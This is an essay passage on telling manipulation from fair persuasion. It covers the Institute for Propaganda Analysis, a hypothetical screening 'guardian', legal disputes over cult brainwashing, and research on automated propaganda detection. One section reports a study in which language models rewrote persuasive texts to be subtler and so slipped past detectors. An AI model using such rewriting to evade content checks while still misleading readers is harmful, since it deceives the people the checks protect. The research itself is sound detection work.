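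Teachers took up the list quickly. According to Sproule's *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices* (2001), Edgar Dale, a member of the Institute's board, praised the list for reducing complicated fallacies to terms a fourteen-year-old could understand. Pupils at a Bronx high school wrote a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices". Schiffrin reports that the Institute corresponded with some 2,500 teachers and claimed by the late 1930s that a million schoolchildren were using its methods. The Institute also published a book by Alfred McClung Lee and Elizabeth Briant Lee on the speeches of Father Charles Coughlin, an antisemitic radio priest. In its analyses of political speeches, the Institute put a small icon after each phrase to show which device the speaker had used.

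Readers could not use the devices to decide which side to support. The Institute knew this, and noted in its first newsletter that opposing party platforms often use similar phrasing. It therefore added a test of conclusions, in which readers judged whether a piece of propaganda would preserve and extend democracy or undermine it. The Institute's account of democracy included the freedom to take part in organisations that promote better working conditions. Bauer (2024), in *Glittering Generalities*, points out that collective bargaining had received statutory protection only two years earlier. He argues that the founders treated their own progressive politics as if it were democracy itself. Filene had told Miller in private that he wanted real "propaganda" against dangerous pressure groups and would give less money to a merely "scientific" movement.

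Other critics thought the list of devices did harm even when analysts applied it fairly. Some of the Institute's advisers wondered whether labelling devices made pupils cynical about everything. As war approached, the Institute pointed out self-serving language in both British and German statements. The columnist Max Lerner said the Institute was turning Americans into "a nation of amateur detectives", and that the resulting "universal skepticism" helped Hitler by leaving the country undecided.

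Lerner wanted Americans to become alert to Nazi strategy, so he was partly complaining about the Institute's even-handedness, which the swap test rewards. But he had also noticed a real gap, because someone who learns to spot name-calling will distrust messages 3 and 4 equally and still won't know how to weigh messages 1 and 2. If they decide that everyone who writes about the text is using tricks, they have become more resistant without gaining *discernment*, which means resisting bad influence more than good.

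Early experiments don't settle whether the lessons had this effect. According to Sproule, researchers soon found that lessons on the seven devices did not reliably stop propaganda from changing attitudes. This doesn't fit well with Lerner's fear, because people who had become sceptical of everything should have been harder to persuade. But the lessons could have reduced people's trust in general even if they failed against a particular piece of propaganda.

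The Institute suspended its work in January 1942, shortly after the United States entered the war. It explained in its farewell issue that opponents of the war effort might misuse dispassionate analysis. Miller thought analysis was needed more than ever in wartime, and said the Institute had simply run out of money. A congressional committee under Martin Dies, which had become preoccupied with communist subversion, had also been investigating the Institute.

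### When one side uses a technique more

A rule can treat both messages in every pair alike and still affect one side more. Suppose 100 messages argue that the text had several authors and 100 argue that it had a single author. Name-calling appears in 60 of the messages for several authors and 20 of those for a single author. A guardian that blocks every message containing name-calling will pass the swap test, but it will deliver 40 messages for several authors and 80 for a single author.

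The user misses no reasons if the blocked messages contained only insults. But the user may take the 80 messages as a sign that most people who have thought about the question favour a single author. The guardian could prevent this by telling the user how many messages it blocked on each side.

The Institute faced an accusation of this kind. In 1939 Hadley Cantril, a psychologist and former president of the Institute, told Miller that people such as the pollster George Gallup kept criticising it for analysing only reactionary propaganda. Cantril noted Miller's usual answer, that at least 90% of the propaganda Americans encountered was reactionary. Bauer takes the exchange as a sign that both men were especially alert to reactionary propaganda. A month later the Institute published an analysis of communist propaganda, over the objections of the psychologist Leonard Doob, another board member.

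If Miller was right about the 90%, even a neutral analyst would have criticised mostly reactionary propaganda. We can't tell from the criticism alone whether he was right, because the Institute also chose which campaigns to examine. Choosing them at random from newspapers and broadcasts would have removed that doubt. The argument has returned with today's disinformation research. Schiffrin (2024), in *Scholars Convene to Reconsider Columbia University’s Legacy of Media Literacy Teaching*, reports that Republicans have subpoenaed researchers in the field and accused Democrats of partisan censorship.

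### Emotion and slogans can carry reasons

The Institute warned that propaganda works through emotion and taught readers to examine issues calmly, but it did not condemn all emotion. The preface to its first volume notes that people felt an all-consuming drive to eliminate smallpox, typhoid and cancer, and that the scientists researching them held back only *irrelevant* emotions.

This distinction is sensible, but a guardian that relies on it is no longer screening by technique alone. It has to check the facts to tell whether a fear is fitting, so it will treat equally frightening messages about the dangerous tumour and the harmless mole differently.

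Slogans raise a similar problem. A list of suspicious techniques might well include them, since they are short, catchy and often emotional. The American Historical Association cites "No Taxation without Representation" as a slogan that still influenced people long after its own time. The phrase states a principle that the listener can accept or reject, so a guardian that blocked it for being a slogan would block a political argument.

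Miller claimed that analysis can't hurt propaganda for a good cause. But if a guardian labelled the Red Cross slogan "All you need is a heart and a dollar" a Glittering Generality, the label might put off donors without revealing anything wrong with the charity.

### Who writes the list

Suppose a pastor who wants to protect his congregation from former members proposes a rule against personal testimony. He can truthfully say that vivid stories mislead people and that the rule also applies to conversion stories. But the church has scholars and an official history, while the people who left have little except their own experience. The rule would pass the swap test but silence mainly the former members.

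To detect this, an auditor would have to look at the messages people actually receive. If a rule removes far more messages from one side, its designers should have to show that the technique misleads people often enough to justify the loss. They could also agree on the list of techniques with people who hold the opposing view, before anyone knows how many messages from each side it would block.

Calling a technique a trick can also prejudge whether its use is legitimate. Hobbs and McGee note that an earlier, 1936 version of Miller's list repeatedly used the word "trick", which suggests that the devices are wrong in themselves. Yet the Institute allowed for good propaganda in its definition, and asked in its discussion notes whether people could use the devices in a right way. Bauer applies the list to the Institute itself, classing "bad propaganda" as Name Calling, "science" as Transfer and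 "democracy" as a Glittering Generality. A guardian that tells its user to beware of "manipulators" may also be using Name Calling.

### Sound arguments in bad messages

Suppose a fifth message reads: "Only cowards still cling to a single author. Chapter nine names a king who was born two centuries after that author died." The insult is the same as in message 3, but the rest may be the best evidence the user has ever seen on the subject. A guardian that blocks the message because of the insult also keeps that evidence from the user.

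The problem comes from judging whole messages. A guardian could instead flag the insult, or remove it and deliver the sentence about the king. Removal works here because the insult is in a separate sentence. It is harder when a loaded word is part of the argument. In the claim that a tax is theft, the word "theft" is provocative, but it is also the conclusion the speaker wants to defend.

An exercise that the Institute for Propaganda Analysis reprinted in December 1937 shows how much a technique rule can discard. Sam Tucker, an Illinois newspaper columnist, took passages from two political speeches and replaced every fine-sounding word he could not define firmly with "blah". Little else remained of either passage. Tucker meant to be funny, and he treated both speakers alike. But one speaker had claimed that private enterprise, regulated to prevent privilege and coercion, is the only economic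 system compatible with intellectual freedom. That claim is vague and probably too strong, but people can argue about it as long as its words are left in place. The sociologist William Garber made a related criticism of the Institute in 1942, that breaking a statement into parts and examining each one calmly does not necessarily lead to understanding.

### When screening by conclusion is reasonable

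Some harmful messages use no suspicious technique. A fraudster can write politely and without urgency to ask a pensioner to move her savings to a "safer" account. A guardian that looks for flattery or pressure will miss the message, but one that holds every request to send a large sum to a new account will catch it. This is screening by conclusion, where the conclusion is an action the message asks the user to take.

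A user who has been suicidal might similarly ask a guardian to block anything that urges them to kill themselves, including gentle, well-reasoned messages, which may be the most dangerous. Unlike the devout user's request, this one concerns an act that the user could never reverse, and they make it because they know their judgement may fail in a crisis. It also leaves them free to read about suicide and to hold any opinion about it.

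If her guardian holds up an honest payment, the pensioner will probably find out when the person expecting the money complains. She can then ring the bank and release the payment a day late. A user whose guardian blocks every argument for several authors has no such way to discover a mistake.

A user may also be tired of a question they have examined thoroughly. After a year of reading about the text's authorship, they could reasonably ask not to receive the same arguments again, since these take time to read and are unlikely to teach them anything. The guardian can honour this request by blocking the arguments the user has already considered and delivering new ones, such as a report of a newly discovered manuscript. If it also blocks that report, it is withholding evidence the user hasn't examined and is protecting the belief.

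The guardian still has to decide what counts as new. An old argument can be far more convincing when a better writer explains it, and the user may never have seen it explained well. The guardian could tell the user that this is a clearer version of something they have read, and let them choose whether to read it.

The rule about suicide needs a limit too. If a guardian blocked every message that presents death as acceptable in some circumstances, it would block an essay arguing that the law should permit assisted dying, along with messages urging the user to die. A narrower rule that blocked only messages urging the user to act would let the essay through. In a crisis, the user might want the guardian to hold back the essay too, and the guardian could deliver it once the crisis had passed.

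## Brainwashing accusations against new religious movements

In the 1970s some young Americans and Europeans gave up university or a career to join new religious movements, such as the Unification Church of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. Many parents believed the groups had brainwashed their children, but the members said they had chosen their faith. Psychologists, sociologists and judges argued for decades over how an outsider could tell which was true.

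### From Chinese prisons to religious workshops

The journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" into English in 1950 to describe how the Chinese government seemed to make people cooperate with it. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese intellectuals who had been through the process, which the Chinese authorities called "thought reform", and published a book about it in 1961. The psychologist Edgar Schein, whose book came out the same year, studied prisoners and preferred the term "coercive persuasion". In his account, captors break down a prisoner's confidence in his old identity, then offer him a new one and reward him until it becomes stable.

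Even in captivity, the results were modest. Few of Lifton's Western subjects remained committed to communism once they were free, and only 21 of the thousands of Americans captured in Korea refused to go home.

Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist, connected this research with religious groups. She had worked at an army research institute, and in the 1970s she began to argue that some groups produced similar changes in recruits whom nobody had locked up. One of the people she examined was David Molko, whose lawsuit reached the Supreme Court of California in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988). Molko was 27, had just qualified as a lawyer and was unsure what to do with his life when two strangers invited him to dinner at a San Francisco bus stop in January 1979. His account of what followed shows how the process was supposed to work:

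1. The recruiters hide who they are. Molko asked whether they had a religious connection, and they said no.
2. The group takes over the recruit's time and surroundings. At a farm in Boonville, lectures, exercise and discussions filled Molko's days, and a member went with him even to the bathroom.
3. It amplifies worries that the recruit already has, and then offers to relieve them.
4. It teaches the recruit to distrust outsiders. By the time Molko's parents flew in to see him, he had learned to regard them as agents of Satan.
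5. When the group finally reveals its identity, the recruit can no longer judge the news independently. Molko found out on his twelfth day, was angry and confused, and stayed.

A witness could confirm or deny most of what happened in the first four steps. The fifth is a claim about Molko's state of mind, and most of the dispute is about whether anyone can establish it.

Brainwashing is much harder to establish when nobody is physically held captive. Prison guards could decide whether a prisoner ate or slept, and nobody thought he stayed by choice. When Molko said on his second day at Boonville that he wanted to leave, members told him that he was free to go and that a bus would depart at three in the morning. They urged him to stay, and he did. He may have stayed because they had overpowered his judgement, or because he liked them and was curious, and an observer at the farm would have seen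 the same thing in either case.

### How many people joined

If the technique were irresistible, most people who went through it should have joined. The sociologist Eileen Barker was able to check this in the Unification Church. Barker (2011) recounts in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that a member asked whether she would study the church, and that she spent about two years negotiating terms. She insisted on independent funding, and on a complete list of British members so that she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time and gave questionnaires to members and comparison groups. Field's catalogue entry, *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church*, lists samples of 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 people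 who applied to attend them.

Barker followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. According to a review of her book in The Spectator (1984), about 10% joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later.

Marc Galanter found something similar among 104 Americans who attended a sequence of workshops lasting up to 21 days. In *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), he reports that 71% dropped out after the first two days and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than people who dropped out late. Both sides can cite this finding, since lonely people may be easier to manipulate and may also have better reasons to want a community.

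These figures refute what many parents had been told, that the church's techniques were nearly irresistible and their effects nearly permanent, but they don't show that the techniques had no effect. Defenders of the brainwashing theory reply that no responsible advocate ever claimed brainwashing worked on everyone. They also find it striking that 4% gave up their ordinary lives, when only about 1% of the audience came forward at Billy Graham's revival meetings and those people then went home to their jobs. The comparison is loose, because Barker's subjects had already shown enough interest to give up a weekend.

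To measure the effect of the workshops, a researcher would need to know how many of the same people would have joined without them. Suppose 1% would have joined after an open evening with a leaflet and a frank discussion. The workshops would then account for about nine of the ten percentage points. But they offered arguments and friendship as well as pressure, so this comparison would not show how much of the difference was due to manipulation.

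Barker's figures may also understate what happened at Boonville, in California. She studied the church in London, and its critics regarded the Boonville operation as unusually systematic and effective. Nor does leaving later prove that someone joined freely, since a person who sees through a fraud after two years has still been defrauded.

### The cost of leaving

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki thought both sides were wrong to focus on how groups recruit. In the late 1990s he defended a narrower concept of brainwashing, meant to explain why some committed members find it so hard to leave. On his account, a group brainwashes members when it changes them so thoroughly that leaving comes to seem unbearable, even if they have become unhappy there. This might happen to only a small share of members.

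An inequality expresses part of the idea. Let *V* be how much a member values life in the group, *W* how much they value the life they could have outside, and *C* the cost of leaving. The member stays as long as *V* > *W* − *C*. Persuasion normally works by raising *V*. Zablocki was interested in members who stay because *C* is high, even though *V* has fallen below *W*.

Barker's figures are compatible with this, because *C* stayed low for people who left within two years. Tracy Leal, who sued alongside Molko, is a plausible example of the theory. She admitted that nobody had restrained or threatened her, but said she had stayed because she came to believe her family would be damned in hell forever if she left.

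But ordinary commitments also make leaving harder. A nun who gives up her vows may lose her home, friends and sense of purpose, and may also fear for her soul. Zablocki's concept must distinguish her from Leal, and how *C* became high might do that, though how high it is can't. The nun knew what she was joining, whereas the recruiters at the bus station gave Leal an evasive answer when asked whether they were a religious group.

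### Rescue by force

Parents who accepted the strongest version of the theory had a reason to override their child's wish to stay, because they believed the church had destroyed the child's capacity to choose. Some paid "deprogrammers", sometimes tens of thousands of dollars or pounds, to seize their adult children and argue with them behind locked doors until they gave up the faith. Deprogrammers abducted Molko as he left his final bar examination and took him to a motel, where he renounced the church after three days.

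Deprogramming fails the swap test badly. The parents accused the church of isolating recruits, controlling their surroundings and wearing down their resistance. Deprogrammers did the same things to persuade recruits of the opposite conclusion, and also held them captive. Barker found that deprogrammed children often returned to the movement more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. In 1987 a committee member of FAIR, a British anti-cult group, was convicted of kidnapping and injuring a Scientologist he had tried to deprogramme.

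Other parents went to court. In the California Court of Appeal case *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), the parents of five adult members of the Unification Church sought to become their temporary conservators, with power to decide where they lived and to have them deprogrammed. The law then allowed temporary conservatorships for anyone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons", a phrase legislators had written mainly to protect the property of old or ill people.

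The parents' psychiatrist interviewed each member for about an hour and a quarter. He reported childlike smiles, short attention spans, a limited vocabulary and a preoccupation with their own selfishness, and attributed these to coercive persuasion. A psychologist asked the members to draw pictures and said the drawings resembled those of prisoners of war, but conceded that her findings fitted no standard diagnosis. A psychiatrist for the members replied that coercive persuasion without drugs, hypnosis, captivity or some greater fear was only a speculative theory. He said the members' experiences were usual in religious devotion. Another psychologist tested the members and found nothing wrong.

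The trial judge granted the conservatorships and mentioned the love he saw between parent and child. The appeal judges set aside the two orders still in dispute. They held that the statutory phrase was too vague to apply to "the world of ideas", because advertisers and salesmen expose everyone to artful persuasion and no court has a universal truth against which to measure religious deceit. They also asked how a judge could decide whether faith or coercion had changed someone's life without judging the faith itself.

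By then, the other three members had recanted and consented to the conservatorships. Their parents could see this as recovery, and the church could see it as the result of deprogramming. Each side had a theory that explained away whatever the members said while with the other side. Once people accept such a theory, a member's testimony can't count against it.

### Expert opinion and the question of fraud

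In the 1980s the American Psychological Association asked Singer to lead a task force, known as DIMPAC, on "deceptive and indirect" methods of persuasion and control. The association's board for social and ethical responsibility rejected the report in May 1987. It said that the report lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed critical approach, and that the board did not have enough information to take a position on the issue. Opponents of the brainwashing theory have often quoted the first statement as a verdict on the theory, while Singer's supporters have preferred the second. Together, the statements mean that her task force had not proved its case, which is a weaker claim than that the case was false.

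*Molko* came before the Supreme Court of California the next year. The majority noted that some authorities, such as Lifton and Schein, thought brainwashing real and effective, while others thought it a myth or effective only with physical abuse or restraint. It declined to choose between them. Since experts disagreed, a jury could decide whether Molko and Leal had been able to think independently when they learned the truth. Six of the seven judges therefore let the two sue for fraud. At this stage the judges had to read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, so their ruling was not a finding that anyone had been brainwashed.

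The majority distinguished the case from *Katz* by what the plaintiffs objected to. Molko and Leal, former members who accepted that their faith had been sincere, complained that the church had concealed its identity to bring them into a controlled environment. The judges could treat that as conduct and penalise it without deciding whether Moon was the Messiah. They thought liability would place only a marginal burden on the church, which could still preach, raise funds and seek converts openly.

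Judge Carl Anderson dissented. He thought the lie about the church's identity had stopped mattering once the recruits knew the truth and stayed, so their real complaint was about their conversion. In his view, the evidence showed that they were still reasoning. Molko had complained about the lectures, threatened to hit a member who was following him, and gone on doubting that Moon was the Messiah. This is a good objection to the idea that recruits were robots, but a less convincing defence of the deception, which had already given the church twelve days of Molko's undivided attention. The recruiters had deliberately prevented him from taking the source into account. A member told him that the lie was necessary because people who had heard bad things about the church tended not to listen.

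The court rejected Leal's claim for false imprisonment because it rested on threats of divine punishment, which were protected religious speech. The judges were thus willing to examine how the church got her to the farm, but not the belief that, on Zablocki's theory, may have kept her there. A similar claim by Robin George against the Hare Krishna movement also failed. A jury had awarded George and her mother $32.5 million, which the judge cut to $9.7 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules*, the appeal court held that George needed to show physical restraint.

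In *United States v. Fishman* (1990), Steven Fishman, charged with mail fraud, argued that he had been insane at the time because the Church of Scientology had brainwashed him. The federal judge found that scientists did not generally accept the theory that religious groups practise thought reform on people they don't hold captive, and so refused to let Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe testify to it. The ruling made such testimony much harder to use in American courts. It concerned the admissibility of the science, so it left open whether particular groups had lied to or exploited their members.

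### France and Japan

French law still refers to the victim's state of mind. A 2001 law made it a crime to exploit someone in a state of "psychological or physical subjection". In May 2024 legislators also made it a crime to put or keep a person in that state. A prosecutor must show that the subjection resulted from serious or repeated pressure, or from techniques likely to alter the person's judgement. The subjection must also have seriously damaged the person's health or led them to do, or fail to do, something that gravely harmed them. The basic penalty is up to three years in prison and a fine of €375,000.

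The harm requirement lets a court begin from an injury, although the court must still establish that subjection caused it. Without the requirement, a court would have to decide whether a contented believer's judgement had been "altered", as the parents' experts tried to do in *Katz*.

Japanese authorities acted against the Unification Church mainly over money. In 2022, a man whose mother had donated large sums to the church assassinated former prime minister Shinzo Abe, whom he associated with it. That December, parliament passed a law to regulate manipulative fundraising, according to Qazinform's *Japan court backs dissolution of Unification Church*. The government asked for the church's dissolution in October 2023, and the Tokyo District Court ordered it in March 2025. The court found that the church had taken at least 20.4 billion yen from more than 1,500 people.

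The church objected that about 18.6 billion yen of this came from private and court-mediated settlements, according to The Japan News' *Tokyo High Court Upholds Unification Church Dissolution Order* (2026). A defendant may settle a weak claim to avoid a trial, so the total doesn't measure proven wrongdoing exactly. But the district court noted that complaints continued after the church promised in 2009 to obey the rules. The High Court upheld the order in March 2026, and it took effect immediately. The church lost its tax privileges and its status as a religious corporation, and a liquidator will use its assets to compensate victims.

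Japan's Supreme Court rejected the Unification Church's final appeal against dissolution on 22 June 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan Top Court Finalizes Dissolution Order for Unification Church* notes that the court had never before finalised such an order over civil wrongs; earlier dissolutions had followed crimes. According to the agency's French report, *La Cour suprême confirme la dissolution de la secte Moon au Japon*, the judges cited very serious financial and psychological harm from years of soliciting donations, and saw no other effective way to stop it. They considered the effect on religious practice indirect, and followers may go on worshipping together without the corporation. None of these reasons requires a finding that the church's members could not think for themselves.

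### From a strange belief to a manipulator

Barker observed that journalists and the public used the word "brainwashing" to explain what otherwise seemed inexplicable. She had been puzzled herself by a Cambridge history graduate who sold flowers in the street and believed that Moon was the Messiah. The reasoning behind the accusation often runs as follows:

1. No reasonable person would believe this.
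2. This person believes it.
3. Something other than reasons must have produced the belief.
4. Somebody must therefore have manipulated the person.

The first premise depends heavily on what the observer finds familiar. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), which the judges in *Katz* quoted at length, the US Supreme Court pointed out that a hostile jury could also find the miracles of the New Testament false. "Men may believe what they cannot prove," the majority wrote. The step from 3 to 4 is weak as well. Manipulation requires a manipulator, even on the account that treats it as bypassing reason, but people can take up beliefs without one because they are lonely, grieving, or in love with a believer.

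A strange belief can still be some evidence of manipulation. In an invented example, manipulation causes 20 of every 1,000 changes of belief, and neighbours find the new belief absurd in 12 of those 20 cases and in 98 of the other 980. Of the 110 absurd beliefs, 12 came from manipulation, so absurdity raises the probability of manipulation from 2% to about 11%. A neighbour who alleged manipulation whenever a new belief seemed absurd would be wrong in 98 of the 110 cases. If manipulation caused 300 of the 1,000 changes and the other rates stayed the same, absurdity would raise the probability from 30% to 72%. How much to infer from a strange belief therefore depends on how common manipulation is, which is what the two sides disagree about.

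A guardian that reasoned this way would judge persuasion by its conclusion rather than its methods. It would warn a user about a Unification Church lecture but not about an equally high-pressure weekend run by the user's own church.

### Dismissing real abuse

The church may have wronged people even if it brainwashed nobody. Barker's 90% figure doesn't show that the other 10% were treated well. Near the end of her membership, Leal sold flowers from seven in the morning until midnight on 19 days out of 20. Molko gave the church $6,000 after its leaders told him that it desperately needed money for taxes. Such complaints deserve investigation whether or not the people who made them could think for themselves at the time.

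A guardian could also have given most of the useful protection early on, without a theory of mind control. It could have told Molko at the bus stop that his hosts belonged to the Unification Church, which is what he had asked them. It could have offered him a way back to the city at a better hour than three in the morning, and suggested that he wait a week before donating. It would have had much less to offer Leal once she believed that leaving would damn her family. It could have put her in touch with former members, or with her parents if she was willing, but it could not have called her fear a trick without taking a side on whether the belief was true.

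## Automated detection of propaganda and persuasion techniques

A guardian that screened by technique would need software that recognises the techniques. Computer scientists have worked on this for several years, mostly with news and political speech. Many of their labels, such as name-calling and appeals to popularity, closely resemble Clyde Miller's.

### How researchers set up and score the task

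Researchers begin with a list of techniques, each with a definition and examples. Annotators then go through documents and mark each stretch of text, called a span, that uses one of the techniques. In "Only cowards still cling to a single author", they might mark "Only cowards" as name-calling. The researchers train a model on some of the marked documents, or prompt a language model with the definitions, and test how well it reproduces the annotators' marks on other documents.

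Suppose the annotators marked 10 sentences in an article. The model marks 8, and 6 of these are among the annotators' 10. *Precision* is the share of the model's marks that are correct, 6/8 or 0.75. *Recall* is the share of the annotators' marks that the model found, 6/10 or 0.60. The *F1 score* combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67.

F1 penalises false alarms and missed techniques symmetrically, though a user may mind one much more than the other.

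Models are scored against annotators' marks, but annotators disagree with each other. If two trained readers would score only 0.7 against each other, a model that scores 0.7 against one of them does as well as a trained reader. To reduce disagreement in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) had two people annotate each document, held meetings about unclear cases, and had a curator for each language correct the result.

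### The shared tasks

Much of the progress has come from shared tasks, competitions in which many teams work on the same data. In *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, part of a long-running series of shared tasks, Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) asked teams to find propaganda fragments in news articles and, separately, to identify which of 14 techniques a given fragment used. Of the 250 teams that signed up, 44 submitted results on the test data. The best systems combined several transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models.

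Later tasks added techniques, languages and pictures, as Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) recount in *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task*:

| Task | Material | Languages | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval 2020 | News articles | English | 14 |
| SemEval 2021 | 950 memes from Facebook groups | English | 22, two of them purely visual |
| SemEval 2023 | News articles | Nine | 23 |
| SemEval 2024 | More than 10,000 memes | Several, including Bulgarian and Macedonian | 22 |
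| SlavicNLP 2025 | Parliamentary debates and social media | Bulgarian, Croatian, Polish, Russian, Slovene | 25 |

In the 2025 task, teams again had to detect whether a paragraph contained any technique and then name the techniques. The best detection scores were around 0.9, but politicians use these techniques so often that a program could score well by flagging every paragraph. The table compares the best systems with that rule, whose scores are calculated from the number of paragraphs that contain a technique. The last column gives the best macro F1 for naming the techniques, which is the average of the separate scores for each technique.

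| Language | Paragraphs with a technique | F1 from flagging everything | Best F1 for detection | Best macro F1 for naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 54% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Croatian | 46% | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Polish | 63% | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Russian | 75% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Slovene | 32% | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

In Slovene, the best system clearly outperformed a rule that flags everything, but in Russian it did only slightly better than that rule. The Croatian score is the highest, but it is based on only 74 paragraphs.

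Naming the techniques was much harder. No system reached 0.5 even on micro F1, which pools all the marks and so gives common techniques more weight. *LLMs for Detection and Classification of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Parliamentary Debates* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2025) describes the system that led on macro F1 in four of the five languages. The system prompted two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, to reason step by step, and split the techniques into two groups so that the models didn't have to handle 25 definitions at once. The organisers found only modest improvement on earlier competitions and judged performance "still below usable levels" even for the easier techniques.

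### Loaded words and false comparisons

The 2026 corpus by Piskorski and colleagues helps explain which techniques are easy to identify. It contains 7,412 marked spans from 222 documents in Bulgarian, Polish and Russian. As a baseline, they trained a simple program that uses only sequences of three to five characters. Its task was to identify the technique in a span already known to contain one, without the surrounding text.

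| Technique | F1, Bulgarian | F1, Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Name-calling | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Straw man (attacking a distorted version of an opponent's view) | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| False equivalence (treating unlike things as comparable) | 0.07 | 0.00 |

A program that relies solely on clusters of letters can detect a technique only from traces in the wording, such as "traitor" or "catastrophe", but a straw man can consist entirely of neutral words. To recognise one, a reader has to remember what the opponent said. To recognise a false equivalence, they have to know enough about both things to see that the comparison fails. The annotators also found these techniques difficult, along with whataboutism, which answers a criticism by pointing to somebody else's fault.

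Rarity is another possible explanation, since the corpus has 1,110 examples of loaded language and only 74 of false equivalence, but it can't be the whole one. In Bulgarian, the program scored 0.26 on attacks on someone's reputation and 0.60 on loaded language, even though it had slightly more examples of the attacks (393 and 363). It scored 0.14 on deliberate vagueness and 0.46 on phrases that shut a discussion down, even though it had more examples of vagueness (145 and 129).

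Larger models that the same researchers trained on whole sentences did better on some of the hard techniques. They scored 0.40 in both Bulgarian and Polish on red herrings, which divert attention from the main topic. They scored zero on false equivalence in all three languages, but the test sets contained only 15 examples of it in total, so this is weak evidence of how a model with more training would do.

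The researchers also asked five language models to find six broad strategies without giving them training examples. When the models looked for all the strategies in a sentence at once, their micro F1 scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.40. When they looked for one strategy at a time, they scored between 0.33 and 0.50 on manipulative wording and between 0.08 and 0.28 on distraction. All five models, which include GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so these scores probably underestimate what a guardian could now do. Models that know more about the world should improve most on techniques that take such knowledge to recognise.

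None of the 25 techniques covers omission, which Miller included in Card Stacking. False implications can also go undetected. Suppose three members of a congregation, all over ninety, die after a new pastor arrives. A former member writes, "Since the new pastor arrived, three members have died." The sentence is true and contains no loaded words, but it suggests that the pastor had something to do with the deaths. A guardian could identify the suggestion as misleading only if it had the members' ages.

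### Bias in the detectors

A detector may learn to recognise topics instead of persuasion techniques. In the 2026 corpus, appeals to values are especially common in documents about abortion, and expressions of doubt are especially common in those about the war in Ukraine. A model trained on such data could learn to treat the word "abortion" as a sign of an appeal to values, and so wrongly flag a neutral report on abortion.

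One team in the 2025 competition, FactUE, tried to prevent this. It had GPT-4 rewrite texts in a neutral style while preserving their meaning, then trained its detector to tell the versions apart. Both versions had the same topic, so the detector could not rely on it. FactUE had the best detection score in Croatian and tied for the best in Bulgarian and Polish, all by narrow margins, so the method at least didn't reduce its accuracy.

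The method doesn't correct bias in the annotations. Suppose annotators notice "murderers" in a speech by a party they oppose but overlook it in a speech by their own. A model that reproduces this habit will get a higher F1 score, because F1 measures agreement with the annotators. The swap test could expose the bias if the people judging the results didn't share it. Piskorski and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations may be partly subjective, that models trained on them might be biased, and that the data don't represent any country's politics in a balanced way.

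Dialect could create a similar problem if annotators took an ordinary regional expression for mockery or exaggeration. The competition offers only indirect evidence on this. Systems did worst on the Russian texts, which came from outside parliament, and the organisers concluded that training on parliamentary debates didn't transfer well. A guardian trained on politicians' speech might therefore make more mistakes about people who write differently.

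### Rewriting a message to escape detection

A persuader who knows that a guardian reacts to loaded words can remove them. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, tested how much this helps. They took human-written persuasive texts from three collections: news articles, diplomats' posts on X, and arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users try to change one another's minds. Four language models then produced new versions of each text by paraphrasing it, making its persuasion subtler and harder to detect, intensifying its persuasion, or writing freely from a one-sentence summary. Four models, all now outdated, had to distinguish these versions from non-persuasive texts.

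| Version of the English texts | Average change in F1 compared with the human originals |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −0.7% |
| Subtler persuasion | −20.4% |
| Intensified persuasion | +5.3% |
| Written freely from a summary | +9.8% |

Evading detection took only an instruction to a language model to make the persuasion subtler without changing the content. The rewritten texts used "might" more often and relied more on plain statements. They were harder to detect in all six languages tested. GPT-4.1 Mini's score fell most on the English news articles, from 0.74 to 0.40.

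Half the texts in each test were persuasive, so a detector that flagged every text would have scored 0.67. The four detectors did no better on the original ChangeMyView arguments, scoring between 0.62 and 0.67. People write these arguments to change someone's mind, which is quite different from the sloganeering in political news.

The study measured whether software detected the persuasion, not whether readers were persuaded. If the original message manipulated readers only through insults and exaggeration, a version without them might be harmless, and a detector would be right to let it through. Evading the detector is dangerous only if the subtler version still misleads, which it may well do if the original relied on a false comparison or an omission, because changing the tone doesn't remove either.

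### What a detected technique proves

A correct mark shows that trained annotators would have given the passage's wording a certain label, but the passage may not be manipulative. In the 2026 corpus of parliamentary debates, annotators found at least one technique in 50% of Bulgarian sentences, 46% of Polish ones and 59% of Russian ones. If every mark proved manipulation, about half the sentences in these debates would be manipulative.

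The list makes this implausible because it includes appeals to authority and values. A patient who hears that cardiologists recommend a drug has received an appeal to authority, and also a good reason to take the drug. Someone who argues about abortion can hardly avoid appealing to values.

Annotations would be more informative if they separated manipulation from rational persuasion. Kong (2025), in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, found no dataset with those two labels, and planned to build one from about 1,000 ChangeMyView comments of each kind. Datasets that use the word "manipulation" may still rely on older lists of techniques. For example, researchers labelled about 9,500 posts from Ukrainian Telegram for a 2025 competition on detecting manipulation, but took their categories from the SemEval tasks.

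### Manipulative cues and their effect on people

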